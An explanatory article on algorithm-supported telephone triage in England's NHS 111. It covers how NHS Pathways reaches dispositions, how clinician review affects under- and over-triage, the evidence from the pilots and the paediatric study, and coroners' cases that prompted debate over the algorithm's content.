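# Algorithmic telephone, emergency and online triage under clinician supervision

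## How triage works and what a supervising clinician can change

Triage means sorting patients by how soon, and where, they need care. Hospitals do it face to face. Many health services also do it by telephone or online, where nobody can examine the patient and a computer program supplies the questions. In telephone triage, a call handler or clinician enters the patient's symptoms into a digital tool, and an algorithm generates advice about which service to use and how urgently (Sexton, Dale and Atherton, 2021, *An evaluation of service user experience, clinical outcomes and service use*). England's NHS 111, Scotland's NHS 24, Denmark's 1813 helpline and Australia's Healthdirect all work this way.

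In England, the person reading out the questions is usually a call handler who is trained in the program but has no clinical qualification; in most other countries it is a nurse. Services that use non-clinicians generally say that clinicians supervise the results, but it is unclear what this supervision achieves. Clinicians may catch patients whose urgency the algorithm underrated, mostly approve whatever is on the screen, or introduce errors by changing correct results.

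### One call

Suppose a woman rings NHS 111, the National Health Service's number for urgent problems that are not obvious emergencies, on a Saturday evening. Her father is 71 and has had stomach pain since lunch. The call handler opens NHS Pathways, the question-and-answer algorithm behind the service, and first asks whether he is conscious and breathing. If either answer were no, an ambulance would be sent at once. He is both, so the call handler selects stomach pain as the main symptom and reads out the next question. Each answer determines which question follows. The questions run from life-threatening problems down to minor ones, so a longer call generally means a less severe problem, according to *How it works*, a guide from NHS Digital, which was then the health service's national technology body. After some minutes the program reaches the outcome "speak to a clinician within 2 hours".

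That outcome, called the disposition, specifies the skills the patient's care requires and how soon they are needed. It is not a diagnosis. The NHS's public guidance (2020) lists dispositions ranging from calling 999 or going to an emergency department to self-care at home. Between these are an urgent treatment centre, an out-of-hours general practitioner (GP), a callback from a nurse, and a pharmacist.

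Several people could have changed this result. The daughter is describing her father's pain secondhand. The call handler has to decide whether "pretty bad" counts as severe, and whether the main symptom is the pain or the dizziness she also mentions. If neither stands out, the call handler should ask a clinical adviser, a nurse or paramedic who supports the call handlers and can take over the call. An hour later another nurse rings back, asks fresh questions and records a new disposition. The call handler's assessment is called primary triage, and the nurse's is called secondary triage. The nurse may use a different program from the call handler's. Clinicians used one called Odyssey in the three English services that *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) examined. The nurse can upgrade the father to a more urgent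 level or downgrade him to a less urgent one.

### Counting the errors

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than their condition warrants, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022) describes the harms of both. An under-triaged patient goes to a slower service and may get worse. An over-triaged patient uses care that someone else needed and may undergo tests or treatments that carry risks and bring no benefit.

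Suppose 1,000 people call in one day and 50 of them are seriously ill. For simplicity, the algorithm sorts the callers into only two groups, urgent and not urgent. All the numbers in this example are made up.

| | Seriously ill | Not seriously ill | All callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated urgent | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Rated not urgent | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| All callers | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 50 patients who needed urgent care, triage rated 40 as urgent. That share, 80%, is its sensitivity. Of the 950 who did not need urgent care, it rated 760 as not urgent, and that share, also 80%, is its specificity. The 10 seriously ill callers in the lower row were under-triaged, and the 190 callers in the upper row who did not need urgent care were over-triaged.

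Predictive value is the proportion of callers with a given rating for whom that rating was right. Of the 230 callers rated urgent, 40 were seriously ill, so the positive predictive value is about 17%. Of the 770 rated non-urgent, 760 were not seriously ill, so the negative predictive value is nearly 99%. Both figures depend heavily on how rare serious illness is. If 500 of the 1,000 callers were seriously ill, an algorithm with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of 80%. A low positive predictive value on a general helpline therefore doesn't prove that the algorithm is bad. A negative predictive value of 99% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because one in five seriously ill callers still went to the wrong queue.

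Designers can make an algorithm give urgent ratings for milder symptoms, so that it misses fewer seriously ill callers but sends more of the others to hospital unnecessarily. They usually lean towards caution. *The Use of the Shock Index to Classify Patients*, a study of triage after mass-casualty incidents, gives the usual reason, which is that missing a critically ill patient does more clinical damage than a false alarm, although too many false alarms can overwhelm the response. Nguyen and colleagues cite the American College of Surgeons' suggestion that, for trauma patients, roughly 5% under-triage and 25% to 35% over-triage are acceptable.

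Real data don't show directly who was "seriously ill", so researchers divide triage levels into urgent and non-urgent and choose a later event as a proxy for serious illness. *Validation of the Gothenburg obstetric triage system*, for example, treats the top two of five colour-coded levels as urgent and counts a patient as under-triaged if she had one of a set of serious outcomes after a lower rating. Sexton and colleagues use two definitions, both limited to patients whom the clinician rated as less urgent than "within 6 hours". One counts those whom an emergency department then rated as needing immediate or very urgent care, and the other counts those admitted to hospital within 24 hours. They rightly call the result "potential" under-triage. The father with stomach pain might have been stable at seven o'clock and much worse by midnight, in which case the first rating may have been reasonable.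 He might also have needed hospital and never gone, in which case the records would wrongly show a correct rating.

### Where clinicians come in

"Clinician supervision" covers at least six arrangements. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a supervisor can reduce risk only with the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. The arrangements differ most in how much power and knowledge they give the clinician. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", controls that appear to work but make no difference. An upgrade that no dispatcher ever acts on would be an example.

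The earliest point at which a supervising clinician can help is during the call. A clinical adviser who takes over can change anything about the call before it reaches a disposition. But advisers mostly hear about calls that the call handler found difficult. When a call goes smoothly, the handler has no reason to ask for help, even if the disposition is wrong.

In a callback, the clinician speaks to the patient and can make the result more or less urgent. NHS Digital's instructions for use of the program, *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device*, tell clinicians to apply their own clinical knowledge and not to rely solely on its output. They don't show whether clinicians do so at two in the morning with a long queue. Patients also have to wait for a callback, and only those whose first disposition made them eligible for one can get it.

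Validation is a clinician's review of an ambulance or emergency department disposition, before it takes effect or while the patient waits. The choice of cases to review matters more than the reviewer's skill. Suppose clinicians in the invented example validate all 230 urgent results and no others. They can spare many of the 190 over-triaged callers an unnecessary trip, but they can also wrongly downgrade one of the 40 who are seriously ill. They cannot help the 10 under-triaged callers, who are among the 770 no clinician reviews. However good the reviewers are, under-triage can therefore only stay the same or increase.

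In an emergency department, a nurse assigns each patient an acuity level, usually from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In some hospitals a machine-learning model first recommends a level, which the nurse accepts or overrides. Because the patient is physically present, the nurse can see a grey face or hear laboured breathing, and so has more information than a telephone clinician. The nurse's decision takes effect immediately.

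Auditing past calls can change how a call handler deals with later ones, though it comes too late for the patients in the audited calls. All staff who use NHS Pathways have some calls audited, and NHS Digital's *Training and continuous quality improvement (CQI)* sets more frequent audits for those who are inexperienced, work infrequently or have fallen below the minimum standard. Managers can also compare call handlers on call length, referral patterns and how often they transfer a call to a clinician.

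The experts who control the algorithm's content are the furthest from any single patient, and they will never hear about the father with stomach pain unless something goes badly wrong. NHS clinicians write the questions, and senior doctors from the medical royal colleges scrutinise them in a group hosted by the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) and described in its *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*. A change to one question affects every later caller who reaches it.

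### Four results of a review

A clinician who reviews an algorithm's result does one of four things: keeps a right answer, corrects an error, approves an error, or changes a right answer to a wrong one. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) call these correct adherence, correct overriding, wrong adherence and wrong overriding. The algorithm's own accuracy is the percentage of all results that were right before the review, which is correct adherence plus wrong overriding. The final accuracy is the percentage that are right after it, which is correct adherence plus correct overriding.

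The scheme assumes a choice between two options, where changing a wrong answer always makes it right. Real triage has more than two levels. If a patient belongs at level 2, a nurse who moves them from level 4 to level 3 reduces the error, but the patient is still under-triaged.

Suppose there are only two triage levels, urgent and non-urgent, and three nurses each review all 1,000 invented calls. Nurse A reads everything closely and makes only 10 changes, upgrading the 10 seriously ill callers the algorithm missed. Nurse B approves all 770 non-urgent results unread, glances at the urgent ones and downgrades 10 people who obviously have colds. Nurse C thinks the algorithm sends far too many people to hospital and downgrades 200: all 190 over-triaged callers, and 10 of the 40 seriously ill callers rated urgent.

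| | Results changed | Agreement with the algorithm | Seriously ill callers with a non-urgent result | Other callers with an urgent result | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | – | – | 10 | 190 | 800 |
| Nurse A | 10 | 99% | 0 | 190 | 810 |
| Nurse B | 10 | 99% | 10 | 180 | 810 |
| Nurse C | 200 | 80% | 20 | 0 | 980 |

Nurse A and Nurse B have the same agreement rate, although one caught every under-triaged patient and the other caught none. Each kept 800 right answers, corrected 10 errors, approved 190 others and made no right answer wrong, so counting these four results does not separate them either. A manager can tell them apart only by counting under-triage and over-triage separately.

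Nurse C looks most like an independent check, having changed one result in five and got 98% of the final results right. But Nurse C also doubled the number of seriously ill callers with a non-urgent result. A high rate of change shows that a clinician is willing to disagree with the algorithm, but not whether the changes made the results more or less urgent, or whether they were right.

Overall accuracy does not settle the matter either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. Final accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations the person rejects. For the invented helpline, Nurse C's 80% agreement gives a range from 60% to 100%. At 99% agreement the range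 shrinks to between 79% and 81%, but the reviewer's choices still matter, because the number of seriously ill callers with a non-urgent result can be anything from 0 to 20. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point: a team's accuracy can rise because people tell good advice from bad, or simply because they accept good advice more often, and the accuracy figure alone does not show which happened.

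Agreement is also hard to interpret because a nurse who works out independently that a patient can wait leaves the same record as one who clicks "accept" without thinking. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes one way round this, having people give their own answer first and counting how often they switch to the algorithm's. But as Schoeffer and colleagues note, people may then cling to their first answer, and in many real settings nobody records a judgement before the recommendation appears.

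The reviewer can usefully be thought of as a second detector that looks for the algorithm's errors instead of for illness. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) takes this approach to human oversight in general. A reviewer then has a sensitivity too, which for under-triage is 10 out of 10 for Nurse A and zero for Nurses B and C. The task is harder than it looks from these figures, because the errors that matter most are rare. Only one in 77 of the 770 non-urgent results belongs to a seriously ill caller, so a nurse who reads them all carefully will find that the algorithm was right 76 times out of 77.

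## From nurse-led NHS Direct to non-clinical call handlers at NHS 111

Before call handlers took over telephone triage in England, nurses did it at NHS Direct, the national helpline that opened in 1998. Decision software supplied questions about the caller's symptoms and suggested an outcome, and the nurse then used clinical judgement to decide what to advise. A nurse's involvement did not guarantee safety. Sam Morrish, aged three, died of sepsis in 2010 after a series of failures that included an NHS Direct call.

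NHS Direct also did little to relieve other services. NICE's *Non-emergency telephone access and call handlers* (2017), a draft review from the body that writes England's clinical guidelines, reports that ambulance and emergency department use continued much as before in the three areas that tried NHS Direct first. The national service then handled 5.18 million calls in three years, during which ambulance use fell by 1.4% a year and emergency department use rose by 0.86% a year, compared with earlier trends. NICE rated this evidence as very low quality and concluded that NHS Direct had made no difference to either.

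The government had three main reasons for replacing NHS Direct. First, people with urgent but not life-threatening problems did not know whom to ring, which is why work on what became NHS 111 began in 2008, according to PoliticsHome's *It's time for an NHS 111 for justice* (2026). NHS Direct had a long 0845 number, and out-of-hours GPs had separate lines. Second, an NHS Direct nurse often had to send the caller on to another organisation, which assessed the problem again. An NHS 111 call handler can dispatch an ambulance or book some appointments directly (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, 2022). Third, call handlers are cheaper to employ than nurses.

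### The four pilots

NHS 111 started in 2010 in Durham and Darlington, Nottingham, Luton and Lincolnshire. In *Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites* (2013), Turner, O'Cathain and colleagues compared these areas with three similar ones without the service. They used records from the two years before the launch and the year after it, covering a total population of 3.6 million.

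The pilots received over 400,000 calls in that first year, and call handlers triaged about 277,000 of them with NHS Pathways, according to the British Medical Journal's press summary, *NHS 111 increases ambulance and urgent and emergency care use* (Medical Xpress, 2013). NICE gives a lower figure of 251,190 calls for the same year. Call handlers referred 28% of the triaged calls to a nurse. The other callers, about 200,000, got their result from a call handler and the algorithm alone, whereas nurses had been in charge of triage at NHS Direct.

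The Department of Health, which commissioned the evaluation, had hoped that NHS 111 would take pressure off emergency services. NICE reports the monthly changes, each with a 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data:

| | Change per month | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department attendances | −0.1% | −3.8% to +3.6% |
| Calls to 999 | +0.3% | −3.1% to +3.7% |
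| Incidents where an ambulance arrived | +2.9% | +1.0% to +4.8% |

Only the ambulance result is clearly different from zero, at 24 extra incidents for every 1,000 triaged calls. Turner and colleagues estimated that an ambulance service attending 500,000 incidents a year could expect another 14,500. The interval for the emergency department result is wide enough to include both a useful fall and a troublesome rise, though the result is often misremembered as an increase, perhaps because of the press summary's headline.

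NHS Direct kept running in the pilot areas, although calls to it fell by almost 20%. The evaluation therefore measured the effect of adding a helpline run by call handlers, not of replacing nurses with call handlers. It also cannot show how many of the extra ambulances were unnecessary. Turner and colleagues thought that a triage system built for people without clinical expertise would inevitably err on the side of caution. Turner suggested that the problem might ease as call handlers gained confidence.

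### The 2013 launch and the return of clinicians

NHS 111 went live across most of England in March and April 2013, before the evaluation appeared that November. At launch, callers in several regions could not get through or waited hours for a callback. NHS Direct had won contracts to run NHS 111 in some areas, but gave them up in summer 2013 because it was losing money on them. The last area joined in 2014, according to *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*.

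Bruce Keogh, then medical director of NHS England, recommended an overhaul. Pulse's *NHS 111 increases demand for urgent care, say researchers* reports that he wanted callers to have more access to clinicians, who would manage the patient's problem instead of only giving advice. NHS England played down the pilot results, partly because the pilots had worked to a different specification from the national service. The objection was fair, but the difference also made the pilots weak evidence that the national service would work.

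To bring clinicians back, NHS England's *Integrated urgent care* indicators for 2023/24 required a clinician to assess at least 50% of triaged calls. The service has not reached that level. In the year to March 2026, clinicians assessed 7.8 million calls, or 45% of those triaged, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026). More than nine million triaged calls ended without a clinician's assessment. The monthly share was 45.5% in June 2026, only slightly higher than the 44.2% recorded a year earlier, in NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, June 2026* (2026). These shares are well above the 28% in the pilots.

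Even the 45% figure is generous. Under NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection Specification 2026-27* (2026), it includes calls that a call handler has passed on for a callback, and it counts a short conversation the same as a full reassessment. The totals also include calls from GPs, paramedics and other professionals who ring NHS 111 to get advice from its clinicians.

The 50% target has since disappeared. The list that took effect in April 2026, in NHS England's *Integrated urgent care key performance indicators 2025/26*, concentrates on callers whose first result was a less urgent ambulance (category 3 or 4) and callers sent to an emergency treatment centre, a category that includes emergency departments. Clinicians should speak to at least 95% of the ambulance group, and the target for both groups combined is 80%. In 2023/24 the targets were 75% for the ambulance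 group and 50% for the treatment centre group.

The stated purpose is to make sure that ambulance and emergency results are appropriate. Since April 2026 NHS England has also collected more detailed counts of the resulting upgrades and downgrades. But no target now requires a clinician to review callers the algorithm sent to a GP, a pharmacist or home, so under-triage among them can go unnoticed.

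### A million calls about children

The largest recent comparison of the two kinds of staff is *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* (Lewis, Simpson and colleagues, *Archives of Disease in Childhood*, 2025). It analysed 972,221 calls about under-16s in Yorkshire and the Humber between February 2014 and March 2017. Each call was linked to any visit to a major emergency department within 48 hours and any urgent hospital admission within seven days.

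A clinician, usually a nurse or paramedic, had some part in 26.5% of the calls, either during the first call or in a callback. Call handlers dealt with the other 73.5% alone. The two groups of children received very different advice:

| Result of the call | Clinician involved | Call handler only | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 31% | 0.9% | 45 |
| GP or other primary care | 45% | 73% | 0.16 |
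| Emergency department | 8.4% | 9.7% | 0.79 |
| Ambulance | 2.4% | 5.3% | 0.50 |
| Other service | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.77 |
| Caller ended the call early | 12% | 11% | 2.02 |

Lewis and colleagues write that clinicians were 45 times as likely to recommend staying at home, but 45 is a ratio of odds. The odds are the share of callers who got the advice divided by the share who did not, and a ratio of odds overstates the difference in likelihood when the advice is common in one group. The gap is still very large in percentages, since 31% is about 33 times 0.9%.

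Parents also seemed more willing to follow a clinician's advice. Among children told to stay at home, the odds of an emergency department visit within 48 hours were 36% lower if a clinician had been involved. Only 2,325 of these 87,169 children (2.7%) went. Applying the 36% reduction to those totals suggests that roughly 4 in 100 attended after a call handler's advice and 2.6 in 100 after a clinician's.

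The results are mostly reassuring about whether clinicians advised children to stay at home when they needed hospital. Children whom a clinician had advised to stay at home had lower odds of a later admission, meaning one within seven days that did not follow a visit in the first 48 hours (odds ratio 0.7, interval 0.5 to 0.96). Children who went to an emergency department on a clinician's advice were more likely to be admitted than those who went on a call handler's advice, which suggests that clinicians identified the sicker children.

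The weakest result concerns children who went to the emergency department despite advice to stay at home. The odds ratio for admission was 1.2 if a clinician had advised them, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.8. Lewis and colleagues describe these children as no more likely to be admitted, but the data are also compatible with a considerable increase. The study did not examine deaths.

### Could the calls themselves explain the gap?

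Nearly all the callers in the clinician group had spoken to a call handler first and reached a clinician because the script or the call handler passed them on, so calls were not assigned to the two groups at random. When the script identified an obvious emergency, the call handler could send an ambulance at once, and that call stayed in the call handlers' group. This would make call handlers look more cautious than clinicians even if both had identical judgement.

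The children in both groups had a median age of two, and the mix of sexes, neighbourhoods and times of day was similar. The main difference was that the complaint was of an "urgent" type in 5.1% of the call handlers' calls and 2.6% of the clinicians'. Lewis and colleagues adjusted for all of these factors. The adjustment barely changed the result for advice to stay at home, where the paper's raw counts give an odds ratio of about 47 and the adjusted figure is 45. But it reversed the result for "other service". Clinicians gave that advice twice as often as call handlers in the raw percentages, but had lower odds of giving it after adjustment.

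So the recorded differences cannot explain the gap in home care, but the records have limited detail. More than half of the complaints fall into a "mixed or unclear" category, and the adjustment did not include how ill the child sounded or which result the script had reached before the clinician took over.

Clinicians dealt with about a quarter of the calls but gave 92% of all the advice to stay at home. For hidden sorting alone to produce that, the service would have had to pass more than nine in ten of the children who could safely stay at home to a clinician. Call handlers could hardly have done this just by listening. A script could do part of it, by rarely letting call handlers end a call with home-care advice and by sending possible candidates to a clinician. In that case, part of the 45-fold difference would reflect who is allowed to give the advice rather than who judges better.

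It is unlikely to explain everything. Call handlers sent 517,841 children to primary care, and many of them probably had nothing worse than a cold. Lewis and colleagues cite two studies that avoid the sorting problem by following the same call through both assessments. In these studies, clinicians downgraded nearly three-quarters of the results they reviewed.

The difference in emergency visits is harder to interpret. Call handlers advised so few parents to keep a child at home that those children should have been the mildest cases, yet they went to hospital more often than those in the clinician group. That supports the idea that parents trust clinicians more. But some children will have improved while waiting for a clinician to call back, and parents who gave up waiting may be missing from the clinician group, because the study excluded 2,303 calls that had no record of an expected conversation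 with a clinician.

The direction of the main finding is therefore believable, but 45 is a poor guide to what would happen if NHS 111 replaced a call handler with a nurse. The calls are also about ten years old. According to NHS England, 14.4% of callers of all ages in June 2026 received self-care advice after a clinician assessed them, less than half the share in the children's study.

### The argument for call handlers

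The main advantage of call handlers is that there can be enough of them to meet demand. NHS 111 answered 18.6 million calls in 2025/26, more than ten times the yearly average for NHS Direct's first three years. Nurses who answer telephones are unavailable to wards and clinics. A caller who cannot get through gets no triage, so a slower service with better-qualified staff could easily be more dangerous. In 2022 nearly 3.7 million NHS 111 callers, about 18%, hung up before speaking to anyone, according to *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*.

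The financial case for NHS 111 is less solid than it looks. In an analysis that NICE summarises, the pilots had only a 21% chance of saving money while NHS Direct was still running. If NHS 111 replaced NHS Direct and the out-of-hours GP lines, it would have a 100% chance of saving money at 4.3 million calls a year and a 93% chance at 7.8 million. The real service is more than twice the size of the 7.8-million-call scenario. The analysis also depended on large assumptions about the savings from closing the other lines, and it did not measure patients' health.

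Supporters of call handlers also argue that they are more consistent, because two callers who give the same answers should get the same result whoever picks up the telephone. Clinicians vary more. Lewis and colleagues cite research in which emergency consultants were less cautious than other clinicians, and children's specialists less cautious than generalists. They treat this as a point in favour of expertise, which it may be, but it also means a child's result depends on which clinician is on shift.

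However, a call that is cheap to handle can lead to an expensive ambulance response. The pilots' extra incidents and the children's study both suggest that non-clinical call handlers send more people to other services than clinicians would. NICE found only three studies comparing the two, none of them a randomised trial. As a compromise, Lewis and colleagues propose that clinicians routinely review the types of call that most often lead to unnecessary emergency visits. Like the current targets, this would do more to reduce over-triage than under-triage.

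They could not tell whether the caution comes from the call handlers or from NHS Pathways. Turner hoped the caution would fade with experience, which makes sense only if it comes from the call handlers.

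## How the NHS Pathways algorithm decides, and who governs its content

NHS Pathways is cautious by design. It asks about possible dangers, worst first, rather than trying to diagnose the patient. The first danger that the caller's answers fail to rule out determines the disposition, so even a call handler who follows the script perfectly will send some people to hospital who turn out to have little wrong with them.

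### From the first question to the disposition

The program has three modules, which NHS Digital numbers from zero. Module 0 covers immediate threats to life and picks up some life-threatening conditions, but not all. It includes questions about consciousness, breathing, choking and fitting, and about a few serious conditions that callers often name themselves, such as a heart attack, a stroke or a severe allergic reaction. Callers who name one of these tend to be right, so the program has a fast route for checking them.

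The breathing checks leave little to the call handler's judgement. NHS England (2026) described them to the coroner who investigated the death of Adam Ankers. If the patient is unconscious, the call handler asks whether they are breathing in and out normally. An answer of "no" or "not sure" leads to a category 1 ambulance, the most urgent kind, and instructions for resuscitation. If the answer is "yes", the call handler checks that the patient takes at least one breath every ten seconds, and then whether the breathing is noisy. Noisy breathing also leads to category 1. NHS England added the ten-second count in 2020 because it is easier to get right over the telephone than a description of the gasping that can accompany a cardiac arrest.

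Module 1 opens with a picture of a body that matches the patient's age and sex. The call handler finds the main or worst symptom and uses short notes called key points to choose a pathway, a chain of questions about that symptom. Every later question depends on this choice. If the caller can't say which symptom is worst, the call handler should use the Early Exit function to pass the call to a clinician. The call handler should also bring in a clinician after three "not sure" answers. Only clinicians can open Module 2, where they reassess or validate calls. In July 2026 the median time from the start of triage to the end of the advice was 320 seconds, according to NHS England's *NHS Pathways monthly triage data* (2026).

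Because the questions stop once the program reaches a disposition, the call handler may never ask the later ones. If the order is right, that should do little harm, since later questions could only have led to a less urgent disposition. But the call handler may be in the wrong pathway, where the important question comes late or not at all. The clinician who takes over the call may also need the answer to a question that was skipped.

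### Why there is no meningitis pathway

Oliver Shelley died in July 2024 after his family told the ambulance service that they feared meningitis. The call handler asked a senior colleague, also not a clinician, whether there was a pathway for meningitis. The call then went into the queue for a clinician because no main symptom stood out.

NHS England (2026) told the coroner that no such pathway exists because the program is meant to work even when nobody suspects the illness. Instead, more than 100 pathways contain a question about a rash that does not fade under pressure, for patients too ill to carry on with normal activities. If the answer is yes, the patient is sent a category 2 ambulance, the second most urgent kind. The pathways for headache, vomiting, rash and behaviour change would all have led to that question, but the call handler chose none of them. The design protects patients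 whose families do not know what is wrong, but Oliver's family feared a specific illness and the call handler could find nowhere to enter it.

The caller also has to be able to judge the rash. NHS England's September *NHS Pathways system update* (2025) says that "not sure" about new marks under the skin now counts as "no" in the bruising pathway. The program treats a suspected sepsis rash the same way everywhere except in the skin rash and allergic reaction pathways. The rule for breathing is the opposite. The change makes sense if most uncertain callers are looking at something harmless, but the update contains no figures on that.

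NHS Pathways also includes few questions about medical history. NHS Digital (2021), replying to the coroner in the case of Hannah Royle, argued that routine questions about history could delay the search for life-threatening symptoms, and that call handlers could not safely judge what an illness or disability meant for the patient. Call handlers ask about history only when it is directly relevant to the symptom, such as heart disease when the patient has chest pain. If a caller volunteers a medical history, the call handler should treat the call as complex and involve a clinician.

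### Who can change a question

The Department of Health and Social Care owns NHS Pathways, and NHS England runs it, according to NHS England's *NHS Pathways*. NHS 111 and ambulance providers use it under a licence that requires them to have clinicians available to call handlers at all times.

Until 2022, any change to the clinical content needed a majority in the RCGP's National Clinical Governance Group. Its successor is the National Clinical Assurance Group at the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, the umbrella body for the colleges. NHS Digital's *Provision of Services for Clinical Assurance* (2022) values the new contract at £2 million. NHS Digital awarded it without competition, on the grounds that only the Academy could bring in all the specialties and that the RCGP offered a narrower range. The contract runs until August 2027 and covers new content and a review of all the older content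 over five years (NHS Digital, 2022).

NHS England calls the group independent, and most members represent outside bodies, including the colleges for emergency medicine, children's health, surgery and psychiatry. But the organisation that made the algorithm agreed to pay for the group's scrutiny, and the group has seats for an NHS 111 representative from NHS England and for the commissioner of NHS Pathways. A separate body, the Emergency Call Prioritisation Advisory Group, decides which ambulance category each emergency disposition receives.

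NHS England's *NHS Pathways Clinical Enquiries Management Process* describes the log through which most requests for change arrive. Providers enter serious incidents, near misses, suggestions and coroners' inquests, and give each a priority. Priority 1 entries involve a high risk of death or serious harm that may stem from the program, and need a solution within 24 hours. Priority 2 entries involve a risk of similar harm that a change to the program could reduce. At least two doctors and two nurses or paramedics discuss every entry. If they see a need for change, the program's clinical authors review the evidence and consider how the change would affect call length and waiting times for ambulances, emergency departments and GPs. A few providers then try the new version before the rest receive it.

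New versions typically appear every 12 weeks, and all users must complete training on each one. The five releases in NHS England's *2025 archived clinical release notes* were 12 to 14 weeks apart. Even a small change adds up over the more than 2.5 million assessments that NHS England counts each month by telephone, online and face to face. Telephone triage alone came to 27 million calls in the year to July 2026. That volume is a good reason to limit the number of questions, since adding one ten-second question to every call would take up about 75,000 hours a year.

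Some changes make the outcome more urgent. Asthma patients used to need both drowsiness and a "deathly colour" to get a category 1 ambulance. Since September 2025, either sign is enough for adults and children over five who are fighting for breath, and confusion or agitation also counts. Other changes make the outcome less urgent. NHS England's *NHS Pathways system update* (2025) for June replaced a category 3 ambulance with a treatment centre visit within an hour for people who have a suddenly cold or pale leg but are not breathless. A year later, NHS England's *NHS Pathways system update* (2026) made the outcome for some painless skin lumps less urgent, "to support demand in primary care". In effect, these changes downgrade every future caller who gives the same answers. NHS England describes them as safe, but the release notes contain no data on what happened to patients.

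### Theo Tuikubulau

Theo Tuikubulau was three when he died of sepsis in July 2022. In the days before, his mother rang 999 and NHS 111 in Devon. She said his lips had turned "a little blue" and he was fighting for every breath. 999 used the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), a commercial script for ambulance calls, while NHS 111 used NHS Pathways. The coroner, Wiltshire (2026), wrote in *Theo Tuikubulau* that the same breathing signs led to category 1 under MPDS and category 2 under NHS Pathways. In May 2026, average response times were just under 8 minutes for category 1 and just over 29 minutes for category 2 (The NHS Alliance, *NHS Activity Tracker*, 2026).

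In September 2025 NHS England explained the difference between MPDS and NHS Pathways to Wiltshire. Under MPDS, if a caller volunteers that a child has turned blue, the call is classed as "ineffective breathing", which is category 1. NHS Pathways did not ask about blue lips, and the caller's answers led to a disposition of respiratory distress, which is category 2. NHS England promised a review. By January 2026 Wiltshire had not heard that the review had taken place, and issued a prevention of future deaths report, which a coroner in England and Wales must send when an inquest reveals a continuing risk to life.

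In March NHS England (2026) replied that neither system needed to change. It argued that putting every patient with any blueness in category 1 would make the category too large and could delay help for the sickest. It also argued that both systems would give category 1 to a child like Theo, who was fighting for breath and whose consciousness was fluctuating.

The argument about numbers is a valid objection to a broad rule. England had about 83,000 category 1 incidents and 408,000 category 2 incidents in May 2026, so moving a tenth of the category 2 incidents to category 1 would have increased category 1 by about half. But the difference NHS England had itself identified concerned children under five in respiratory distress, a much smaller group. NHS England did not estimate how many extra category 1 responses these children would need.

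Wiltshire wrote back to ask how both systems could now give category 1, when the inquest had heard that both had triaged Theo correctly but reached different results. NHS England replied in June in its *Response to Query Regarding Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026). The providers of both systems had run a test call about a child who was fighting for breath and "in and out" of consciousness. Both calls reached category 1, provided the call handler recorded the child as not fully conscious. NHS England added that call handlers should treat any child under five who is going in and out of consciousness as unconscious.

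So the two systems agree about a child who is losing consciousness but still differ over a conscious toddler who is fighting for breath. Under MPDS, that toddler gets category 1 if the caller says "fighting for breath" at the start. Under NHS Pathways, the call handler asks a few more questions, such as whether the trouble came on quickly or the child might be choking, and the result can be either category. NHS England's list of signs for call handlers to check at that point includes grunting and a bobbing head, but not blue lips. The new asthma rule does cover colour, but Theo would have been too young for it.

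MPDS is not perfectly consistent either, since a child whose blueness comes up only later in the call can get category 2. Even so, the test calls did not settle Wiltshire's original concern, which was about breathing. The practical result was a promise to remind services, by the end of June, that a call handler who cannot tell whether a young child is fully conscious needs immediate support from a clinician or call handling supervisor.

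### Muluembet Yohanes

Muluembet Yohanes, 53, had surgery on 24 January 2025 to remove a giant tumour from her pituitary gland, at the base of the brain. The hospital sent her home three days later with written advice to seek medical help immediately if she vomited more than once. On 31 January her son told an NHS 111 call handler that she had had brain surgery and had been vomiting for 48 hours. NHS Pathways has no category for neurosurgery, and the call handler wrongly recorded a head injury. The mistake raised her priority, and the result was "speak to a clinician within 2 hours".

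A clinician rang back in under an hour. The coroner, Lee (2026), in *Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, calls the clinician a pharmacist in one passage and an "ANP", or advanced nurse practitioner, in another. The clinician heard about the operation and the vomiting, and that Yohanes was drinking well, and advised her to stay at home. Neither the call handler nor the clinician asked what the hospital had told her to watch for. Her son rang again the next morning. Nobody assessed her because he was not with her, but he was told repeatedly that she could go to hospital. Less than two hours later she was in cardiac arrest, probably after a seizure. Her blood sodium was critically low, a known complication of the operation. She died on 25 February. Lee could not say whether earlier treatment would have saved her.

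London Ambulance Service had recommended adding neurosurgery to the notes for the head injury and vomiting pathways. NHS England (2026) declined in August 2026, explaining that the program works from symptoms and could not practically include a question for every operation or condition. It also pointed to two existing safeguards. One is a route called "predetermined management plans", for patients who have recently left hospital or have instructions about what to do. The other is a question in the vomiting pathway about any operation in the last seven days, although NHS England acknowledged that the call may end before anyone asks it. In this case, her son's first call came exactly seven days after the surgery, at the limit of that question, and his second came on the eighth day, just outside it.

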